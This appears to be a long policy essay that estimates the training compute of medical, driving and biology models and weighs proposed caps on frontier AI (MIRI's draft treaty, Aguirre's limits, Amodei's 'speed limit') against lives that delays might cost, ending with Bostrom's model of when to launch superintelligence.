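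The dispute may be narrower than either side suggests. "End-to-end" can describe how engineers train a system rather than how many parts it has, and in that sense Waymo's system is end-to-end too. Understanding AI notes that removing the sensor fusion encoder from Waymo's design would make it very similar to the designs Tesla and Wayve describe. Wayve's system also includes a "safety expert sub-system", which sounds a little like Waymo's fast encoder.

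Tesla has the most driverless miles of the three with recent figures. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Over that distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have one or two injury crashes on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence about safety, even if "notable" covers every injury. Six weeks later the total had passed a million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

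On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, writes that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. The total combines two types of car, the Model Y and the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Waymo's cars had 7.4 reported crashes of every kind per million miles up to 2024, most of them scrapes. The Cybercab's crash rate would be the same if it had driven about 1.1 million miles, but Tesla has not published its mileage separately.

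Wayve has carried passengers in London through the ride-hailing company Uber since September 2026. Wayve (2026) describes these rides as supervised, and they add nothing to the record of driverless miles because a person sits in the driver's seat. The person is there partly for legal reasons. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver, and Wayve and Uber did not use Britain's new permit for driverless services. Waabi is taking the same technical approach as Wayve, but it has published no driverless mileage to compare with Waymo's.

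If one of these companies overtook Waymo, that would not show that cars need frontier general-purpose models. Tesla and Wayve have borrowed the network design behind language models and the practice of scaling up, but they apply both to driving. Wayve says it is "building foundation models for autonomy", which would be specialised foundation models. It is less clear whether any of the three starts from a model with broad knowledge, as EMMA did, though Understanding AI says the way Tesla and Wayve describe their systems sounds very similar to EMMA.

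### The missing comparison

Waymo has not published crash rates with and without the Gemini-trained part. Its evidence for that part consists of examples, such as the burning car and a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. A model's broad knowledge could plausibly help in these cases. But in November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet to improve how the cars handle police hand signals, so the present version does not always get them right.

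The timing is also uncertain. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* reported in October 2024 that models with the "world knowledge" of language models were "significantly enhancing" its driving software. If early versions were in the cars by then, they were used for some of the miles driven in 2024 and 2025, and a comparison by date cannot cleanly separate those miles from the rest.

A road trial could quickly detect a large benefit from the Gemini-trained part, but not a small one. Waymo's cars now have about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. To have a good chance of detecting a further 10% reduction, Waymo would need to drive about 2.4 billion miles with the part and as many without it, which would take more than twenty years at its present pace. If the part halved injury crashes, about 77 million miles with it and as many without it would be enough, and the fleet could drive that in less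 than a year.

Waymo could measure the vision-language model's contribution more quickly in simulation, by running its software through a fixed set of rare scenes, such as closed lanes, stopped school buses and officers directing traffic, with and without the model's signal. It already compares versions of its software in simulation before each release, so it may well have these numbers. A third version, with a vision-language model trained only on driving data, would show whether the benefit comes from Gemini's broad knowledge or just from having a slower model that looks at the whole scene.

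## What would a cap on frontier models stop?

A limit on AI training could stop developers from training the system a hospital or robotaxi company uses, or another model the company depends on. Waymo, for example, depends on Gemini to help train part of its driving software. The effect would depend on the terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, would ban new training runs a twentieth the size of GPT-4's or larger. Anthony Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and Dario Amodei prefers tests and waiting periods to a fixed limit.

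### The terms of the proposals

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of data.

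Anyone who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would give a new technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it. The body could also authorise special runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

Some of the treaty's rules would affect people who never train a model with anywhere near 10²² FLOP. Anyone who owns AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move them to monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on methods that would make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train. The draft explicitly permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues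 accept that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

Aguirre would start with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, which in March 2025 was more than any developer had used. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵. He would also limit how fast a running AI system can compute, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips on his conversion. This speed limit would not affect clinics, but it would restrict the number of AI scientists in Cotra and Piper's argument. If each copy of a model performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a connected system could run about a million copies at once, while Cotra and Piper imagined hundreds of millions.

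The plan that Amodei published in November 2026 has five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The fifth part would pace the frontier as a whole and give government the power to block risky training. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait covers only research on AI itself, so a hospital could use the new model in the meantime, but tests before release could hold a model back from everyone.

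In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter measure than Amodei's in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) mainly objects that the bill would extend comprehensive government control far beyond the frontier laboratories, to AI and advanced computation in general.

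### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. A leading company can afford audits, evaluators and delays that might ruin a smaller rival. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also raises the question of who would benefit most from the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation and allows that Amodei may be sincere, but argues that Anthropic should not set the pace because it is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

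In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the bill would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and that he expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold catches more companies as computation gets cheaper. Anthropic's own framework from June was narrower. According to besthub.dev, a technology site, it covered developers above 10²⁵ FLOP only if they also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Few medical start-ups would meet either condition. Sacks's complaint is reasonable if the bill dropped those conditions.

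Some details of Amodei's plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield firms that comply with the federal one. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. Other critics think the plan asks too little of Anthropic. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow down a little when he ought to stop. Lifland wants to pause AI research and then negotiate an international slowdown.

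Amodei's plan applies to companies at the frontier. It does not restrict medical software or driverless cars, so his motives matter less than they would if it did. Any harm to patients would come from the delay to general-purpose models.

### Where real systems fall

The limits in MIRI's and Aguirre's proposals use training computation, which anyone can estimate with the rule of thumb applied earlier to Neuro-VL. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. For each token, a parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. The total is

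training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The largest model in Waymo's driving study had 118 million parameters. The dataset contained 541 million examples, and each had 849 tokens, of which 673 described the scene and 176 described how the road users moved. That is about 4.6×10¹¹ tokens, so one pass through the data would take

6 × (1.18×10⁸) × (4.6×10¹¹) ≈ 3×10²⁰ FLOP.

The true figure is somewhat lower. The rule assumes that every parameter handles every token, but in Waymo's design one part of the network processes the scene and another predicts the movements. Baniodeh and colleagues give an exact formula for the arithmetic in each layer, which yields about 1.2×10¹¹ FLOP for a single prediction, or about 2×10²⁰ for training on all the examples once. By either estimate, the run is less than a thirtieth of the size at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, and would have to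 be more than 3,000 times larger to break the ban. Sixteen H100 chips at half their top speed could do it in about half a day.

There seems to be no published figure for the training compute of the mammogram software in the Swedish trial, but a generous estimate is about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, close to Waymo's figure. The estimate starts from ResNet-50, a common image network that needs about 8 billion FLOP to process a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It assumes that a full-size mammogram might have 150 times as many pixels, and that training makes a hundred passes over a million mammograms. Aguirre puts AlphaFold at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4, or about 2×10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the estimate for adapting the brain-scan model Neuro-VL.

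Large biology models are the exception. The largest version of Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, with each letter as one token. The rule gives about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, twice MIRI's limit. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴. Models of this size are of medical interest because biologists can use Evo 2 to judge whether a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is likely to be harmful.

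The Michigan team built Neuro-VL on Qwen3-8B, a small, free language model from Alibaba. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. For a model with eight billion parameters, that comes to about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so MIRI's treaty would have banned the training of Qwen3-8B.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2×10²⁰ | No approval needed | No report needed |
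| Neuro-VL, adaptation only | 2×10²⁰ | No approval needed | No report needed |
| Waymo's largest motion model | 2–3×10²⁰ | No approval needed | No report needed |
| Mammogram network (generous estimate) | 4×10²⁰ | No approval needed | No report needed |
| ESM3, largest version | 10²⁴ | At the limit | No report needed |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7×10²⁴ | Banned | No report needed |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2×10²⁴ | Banned unless specially authorised | No report needed |
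| DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10²⁴ | Banned | No report needed |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10²⁴ | Banned | No report needed |
| GPT-4 | 2×10²⁵ | Banned | Report |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | Banned | Report, half the cap |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, come from Scher and colleagues. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their frontier models, and the figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. When Aguirre proposed his starting cap, it was higher than the computation used to train any existing model. But the largest training runs had been growing several-fold a year, so some models of late 2026 may exceed it.

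The table probably understates what the companies use now. Waymo's latest large "teacher" models are presumably much bigger than the motion models in its study, and Aidoc has not published the size of CARE. But even if CARE needed twenty times as much computation as the mammogram estimate, it would still fall below MIRI's monitoring line.

### What a cap would cost indirectly

The clearest indirect loss would be to developers of specialised systems, who would have no stronger general-purpose models to build on. GPT-5 models generated Neuro-VL's training examples, Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3, and Waymo built its simulator of rare events from Genie 3. Under MIRI's treaty, the existing versions of these models could stay in use, so hospitals and car companies would keep what they have but lose any improvement that a better starting model would bring. Nobody has measured how much that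 improvement would help patients or passengers, because the published comparisons mostly test whether a general-purpose model helps at all, rather than whether a newer one helps more.

MIRI's research rules could do more harm. A better chip would let a Waymo car run a larger model, but the treaty would restrict research on more efficient AI chips. The 16-chip rule could also cause trouble if negotiators wrote it carelessly. By a simple count, each Waymo car's computer is roughly half as fast as one H100, so a depot with about 35 parked cars might qualify as a cluster that needs monitoring.

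Specialised AI also borrows heavily from research on general-purpose models. Waymo's motion models are transformers, and the study copied its method from two papers on how to scale up language models. Inspectors would probably have classed those papers as restricted research under the treaty. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but expect they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", a field that includes medical imaging and driving software.

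They would have a better chance under Aguirre's proposal, which leaves chip and algorithm research alone. He thinks a cap would encourage companies to make smaller systems "better, more diverse, and more specialized" instead of just bigger.

It is harder to say whether investors would pay for that. Karpf reports that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and nobody expects systems that read mammograms to earn that much. A strict cap would remove much of the reason for the present level of spending. That would free some engineers and data centres for other work, which would make specialised systems cheaper to build. But DeepMind's founders set it up to build artificial general intelligence, and it went on to produce AlphaFold. Money invested in the hope of AGI has sometimes paid for medical tools, and it is unclear how much of it would have reached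 biology otherwise.

Approval delays would mainly affect models between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that could soon include large models for scans or genomes. Their developers would have to wait for two governments to agree. They would also have to show foreign inspectors their code and data, which for a hospital system could mean the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. MIRI's draft would let inspectors see the data only in person at the developer's own secure site, but many hospitals might still refuse. A wait of a few months would matter little for a drug that then needs years of trials, but it would matter more to a developer who retrains a model several times a year.

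### Existing models and the falling cost of using them

Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4 and the Claude models of its time were enough to power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" if developers kept building on them. The clinical evidence is consistent with his view. The fall in errors at Penda's clinics came from a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, and most of the difficulty was getting clinicians to act on good advice.

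AI companies regularly retire old models to free up chips for new ones, and a hospital that relies on a retired model has to switch. A cap would give companies less reason to do this. A hospital that uses an open model such as MedGemma can keep running its own copy indefinitely.

Using a model of a given ability has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Penda's tool cost 4 cents a patient. If that price fell 13-fold in a year, the same quality of advice would cost about a third of a cent, and a clinic could afford to check every note several times.

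The fall in price comes from better chips, more efficient algorithms, competition between companies, and smaller models that developers distil from larger ones. Each proposal would affect these causes differently.

Under MIRI's treaty, the price would probably keep falling for a while and then level off. Engineers could still run existing models more efficiently and distil them into smaller ones, as long as they stayed below the training limits. But they would have no new frontier models to distil, and little freedom to improve chips or training methods. How much improvement remained would also depend on when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could have matched GPT-4 within the 10²⁴ limit by about the end of 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 by the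 spring of 2026. If the treaty took effect now, they could legally train new models at least that good, but the limit would keep them at about that level for as long as the research ban worked.

Aguirre's cap would leave all four causes in place, at least at first. Developers could keep making models below 10²⁷ FLOP better and cheaper. If training methods improved threefold a year, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as capable as one that would need nine times the cap's compute to train today. This is good for patients but weakens the cap, and Aguirre expects that regulators may have to lower it over time. If they lowered it just fast enough to cancel the improvement, the most capable legal model would stop getting better, though running it would still get cheaper.

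Amodei's plan would hardly change the trend. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay some of the improvements that a new model could make to its successors, and a government that blocked a training run could delay others for longer. Meanwhile, companies would keep distilling models and competing.

### Can anyone police an exemption for narrow systems?

Most medical and driving software would not need an exemption from any of these limits, because its developers use so little computation. The difficult cases are large biology models and medical systems that need new language models.

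For a genome model, inspectors could look at the training data. A model trained only on DNA cannot write computer code or plan a cyberattack, whatever its size. Very few biology models are near 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty's technical body could examine each one. But a narrow model can still be dangerous, as the commenter on viral genomes argued. Aguirre agrees that an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and takes no actions. Because of this danger, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Inspectors would have to check for that exclusion as well as whether the model was narrow.

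Inspecting the training data works much less well for medical language models. A model that reads doctors' notes has to understand ordinary writing, and a model that learns from enough ordinary writing becomes general-purpose. A company could add a large archive of clinical notes to a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, call the result a medical model and end up with a rival to GPT-4. MIRI's inspectors could look for this in the code and data, test the model at stages during training and insist on approved methods. They could also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This may be practical because Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier work. The safest rule would be to allow medical language models only as adaptations of existing general-purpose models. Neuro-VL's developers used about a five-hundredth of MIRI's limit on post-training,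 so the rule would still allow much larger adaptations.

Tests of the finished model can show that it is able to write malicious code, but failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, and someone may add it later with a little more training. Aguirre warns that pushing a system very hard on one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to increase the other two. He also notes that driving, "nominally a narrow task", takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably. Waymo, for example, uses a Gemini-trained model to recognise unusual scenes. An inspector would have to decide whether to treat that model as part of the car or as a general-purpose model.

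The limits might also fall closer to the size of ordinary software. If research continued and regulators cut MIRI's monitoring threshold to a third each year to keep up, it would reach the size of Waymo's motion model in a little over three years. Aguirre's cap would take more than thirteen years at the same rate. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues write that without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers.

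The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that limits based on computation go out of date too quickly and are hard to update, and suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models. A start-up could then train a large genome model without inspectors having to decide whether it was narrow. But Alphabet owns Waymo, Google DeepMind built AlphaFold and Google makes MedGemma, so rules for whole companies would cover some of the most useful specialised systems unless the law separated them from the work on Gemini.

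## How many lives would a delay cost?

A cap on frontier models could lead to more deaths in three ways: hospitals and car companies might adopt existing systems later, developers might improve those systems more slowly, or companies might not build AI far stronger than today's, at least for many years. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing these up. For example, citing the Swedish mammogram trial to show the effect of a cap uses evidence about existing software to support a claim about AI that nobody has built.

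Suppose a new treatment would save 100 lives in its first year, 200 in its second and 300 in every year after that. If it starts a year late, it saves none in the first year, 100 in the second, 200 in the third and 300 from then on. The delay loses 100 lives in each of the first three years, or 300 in total, which is one year of the final benefit. The number of lives lost is therefore the length of the delay multiplied by the number of lives the technology would eventually save each year, even if people take decades to adopt it. This assumes that the delay pushes back every step equally. If hospitals could use the wait to train staff or finish trials, fewer lives would be lost.

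### More driverless cars or better ones

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles that year. Waymo's cars now drive a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 210 million a year, which is about one mile for every 16,000 driven nationally.

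At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by about 80%, as they do injuries, they save roughly two lives a year. The 80% figure for deaths is an assumption, because the cars have not driven far enough to measure this.

The number of lives that driverless cars save in a year is the number of road deaths, times the share of miles they drive, times the reduction in deaths per mile. More cars raise the share of miles, and better software raises the reduction. The table compares the present 80% reduction with that of future software that halves the remaining deaths.

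| Share of US miles that are driverless | Lives saved a year at an 80% reduction | Lives saved a year at a 90% reduction | Extra lives from better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (now) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 290 | 330 | 40 |
| 10% | 2,900 | 3,300 | 400 |
| 50% | 14,700 | 16,500 | 1,800 |

Halving the remaining deaths would save as many lives as making Waymo's fleet one-eighth larger. Waymo's mileage has grown more than twentyfold since 2023, and at that pace the fleet would grow by an eighth in under two months. Waymo would still need about five more years at that pace to cover 1% of the miles driven in America, which is 160 times its current mileage.

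If driverless cars eventually drive half of all miles, delaying the whole rollout by a year would lead to about 14,700 additional deaths. Delaying only the better software by a year would lead to less than one additional death if it happened now, and about 1,800 if it happened once the cars were everywhere. A law that kept robotaxis out of cities would therefore do far more harm than a rule that slowed development of the models behind them.

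The best objection is that software may limit the number of cars. If a stronger general-purpose model made Waymo's cars reliable in heavy snow, or on the freeways they stopped using in November, they would drive a larger share of miles and drive each mile more safely. That would be a large benefit, but nobody has shown that the lack of a stronger general-purpose model is holding Waymo back.

The figures in the table are probably too high, partly because driverless cars cannot prevent every kind of death. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by a transport research group, finds that 16% of the people who died on American roads in 2025 were motorcyclists, though motorcycles cover less than 1% of the miles. Few motorcyclists would switch to robotaxis. Another 21% of those who died were pedestrians or cyclists, whom a driverless car helps only if it replaces the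 car that would have hit them.

Roads are also getting safer without driverless cars, which leaves fewer deaths for those cars to prevent. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 in 2025, more than a thousand times the number of lives Waymo's cars probably save in a year. The fall continued in the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths and a near-record low of 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

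### Country roads and freeways

Waymo's safety record comes from city streets, and the reduction in crashes might be quite different elsewhere. Its largest gains came in collisions at intersections, which are rarer on country roads. Cars also travel faster there, and braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles per hour needs nearly seven times the braking distance it needs at 25. Its sensors have to detect a stalled lorry from much farther away, perhaps over a hill or round an unlit bend.

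Robotaxis also make less business sense where few people live. A company has to map the roads, keep cars nearby and provide a data connection for the staff who help the cars remotely, with few fares to pay for it. Yet rural states often have the highest death rates. NHTSA estimates 1.59 deaths per 100 million miles driven in New Mexico and 1.52 in Mississippi, compared with 0.57 in Massachusetts. Speed limits, seat-belt use, the age of cars and the distance to a hospital contribute to these differences.

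The gain per mile could also be larger outside cities, where many people die because drivers are drunk, fall asleep or speed up on empty roads. Driverless cars remove those causes. Human drivers are improving too, though. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) shows that deaths in speeding-related crashes fell by 11% in 2025. Only driverless miles on roads outside cities would settle whether the cars do better than human drivers there.

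### The same sum for breast screening

In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it. At that rate, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers a year with AI, so each year of delay means finding those cancers later or not at all. Nobody has yet measured how many deaths the extra detections prevent, but if one in twenty saved a life, a year's delay would lead to 70 more deaths per million women screened.

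Some countries, such as Denmark, already use AI in routine screening. Screening programmes elsewhere face several obstacles, but a lack of capable models is not one of them.

Gathering evidence takes the longest. Most women who are screened are healthy, so the people who run a programme want to know that a change does more good than harm, which takes years of follow-up. The Swedish trial took almost five years to produce its main result, and by then ScreenPoint had replaced the version being tested. Cautious officials could fairly ask for another trial of the new version, and a company that improves its software every year might never have trial results for its current version.

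FDA clearance and payment are separate decisions. Medicare's extra payment for Aidoc's scan-sorting product began about nine months after the FDA cleared it. A hospital that earns a fee for every mammogram a radiologist reads may lose money if software makes half of those readings unnecessary.

A programme that requires two human readers has to change its rules before the software can save any time. Radiologists then have to learn when to trust the scores, and someone has to check that the software still works after the clinic buys a new X-ray machine. Regional programmes often buy their own equipment, so each one may need its own tender, contract and connection to its image archive. Finding more cancers also creates more work for the doctors who do biopsies and surgery, and a programme that is short of them may delay adopting the software.

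### What sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general theory from such obstacles. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions adapt slowly.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages. Invention produces a new method or ability, such as a better language model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion spreads that product through society. Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers. It describes most of the progress in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation. Narayanan's slides of the same title stress the gap between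 models and products, and warn that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. The chatbot study in Britain fits that warning, because the models did far better alone than the people who consulted them.

The medical and driving evidence mostly supports this theory. Mammography software is still spreading eight years after its first approval, and driverless cars cover a tiny share of American miles after 17 years of work. If invention stopped tomorrow, existing systems would still bring new benefits for many years. On this view, the quickest way to save lives with AI is to pay for trials, change the rules for reading mammograms and issue permits for driverless cars, and governments could do all three while capping frontier models.

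*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Earlier inventions could not help with their own adoption, but an AI that could write the tender, connect the software to the archive and analyse the trial might speed up adoption too. AI scribes have spread through clinics much faster than mammogram software, partly because a doctor can start using a scribe without changing how the clinic treats patients. Stronger general-purpose models might lead to more products that are as easy to adopt. But a screening trial would still need years of follow-up, because stronger models would not change how fast tumours grow.

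### A billion early deaths

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, thinks that slow adoption is a reason to build stronger AI. He expects AlphaFold to improve health much less than general AI agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because medicine needs factories, supply chains and hospitals as well as discoveries. He argues that more research money in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depend on industries that did not exist then, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. In his view, only AI that could do most kinds of work would speed up every step. He adds that the ability that makes such agents useful also makes them dangerous, so removing the danger would mean losing some of the benefit.

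Barnett estimates that a pause that delayed major medical discoveries by a decade could cause around a billion people now alive to die early. About 62 million people die each year, which comes to 620 million over ten years. The yearly number will rise as the world's population ages, but probably not by enough to bring the total to a billion. Barnett's estimate is therefore somewhat high, even if AI could prevent every death, including those from accidents and war. Still, 620 million deaths would be a catastrophe, so the error does little to weaken his argument.

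A more important doubt is whether a ten-year pause in frontier AI would set medicine back by ten years. Scientists would keep working during the pause, using specialised models and existing general-purpose ones, and Barnett's total should exclude anyone saved by the cures they found. The setback would be a full decade only if medicine made almost no progress against the main causes of death without stronger AI. Javorsky's pessimism about how slowly cancer survival has improved makes that more believable, although she draws the opposite conclusion about superintelligence.

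Barnett's figure depends on a forecast that far stronger AI would prevent most deaths. It would be the same if the Swedish mammogram trial had failed and Waymo's cars had crashed as often as human drivers, so more good results from scanners and robotaxis would do little to confirm it.

### Bostrom's break-even

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the forecast benefit against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, and leaves future generations for another paper.

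The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. In the model, a successful launch cures ageing and gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

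Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. People who launch get 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing with probability *x*, so they can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. Launching gives them a longer life on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In general,

acceptable risk = 1 − (years expected without it ÷ years expected with it).

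The answer depends almost entirely on how many years superintelligence would add. The first and third rows of the table are the paper's own results, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Assumption about a successful launch | Acceptable risk that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| People live 1,400 more years | 97% |
| The same, but each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| People live 60 more years | 33% |
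| People live 41 more years | 2% |

If superintelligence gave everyone only one extra year of life, a 3% risk would already be too high. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing, which is a much bolder forecast than better cancer drugs. It also depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year (see the second row). Bostrom does not treat the 97% as a recommendation.

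### How long would it be worth waiting?

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more work on safety. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by some percentage each year. Waiting another year reduces the chance that everyone dies, but some people die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. Waiting is better as long as the first effect is larger.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the model's optimal wait is about eight months. The wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. There is little reason to wait if the risk barely falls, and the wait is short if it falls very fast. The paper's advice is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly for tests on the actual system, when safety work should achieve the most.

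These short waits depend on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during a delay. The model turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The real figure is about 0.8%, or 62 million of the world's eight billion people, because most people are young or middle-aged. With 0.8% in the same formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years, though it would be slightly shorter in practice because people would age while they waited. For a 5% risk, launching at once is still the best choice in the model.

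The same death rate gives a simple test for any pause. About 310 million people, or 4% of everyone alive, die in five years, so a five-year pause would need to save more lives than that. Suppose it halves the risk from AI, as some of Barnett's critics expect of a well-timed pause. If the risk was 20%, the pause removes a 10% chance that eight billion people die, which saves 800 million lives on average. If the risk was 2%, it saves only 80 million, which is too few. The pause breaks even at a starting risk of about 8%.

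This calculation counts only people now alive and generously assumes that a launch would immediately end all ordinary deaths. Even so, anyone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a pause would halve it should support the pause for the sake of the sick as well as future generations.

Barnett accepts this kind of trade-off but disagrees about the numbers. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay for one point would not. He also thinks the risk is very low and that a pause would hardly reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through use rather than years of thought beforehand. But engineers could learn from a crashed aeroplane, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

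Bostrom also warns that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or move the work to less careful countries. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom considers it less risky for a leading company to give up part of its lead than for governments to impose a worldwide ban, although he thinks the leaders are now only months ahead.

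### Should average lifespan decide?

In the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that besides a long life for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and objected that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Another noted that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that the existing-people view is one part of a fuller moral theory and that he would not endorse it by itself. The paper argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to.

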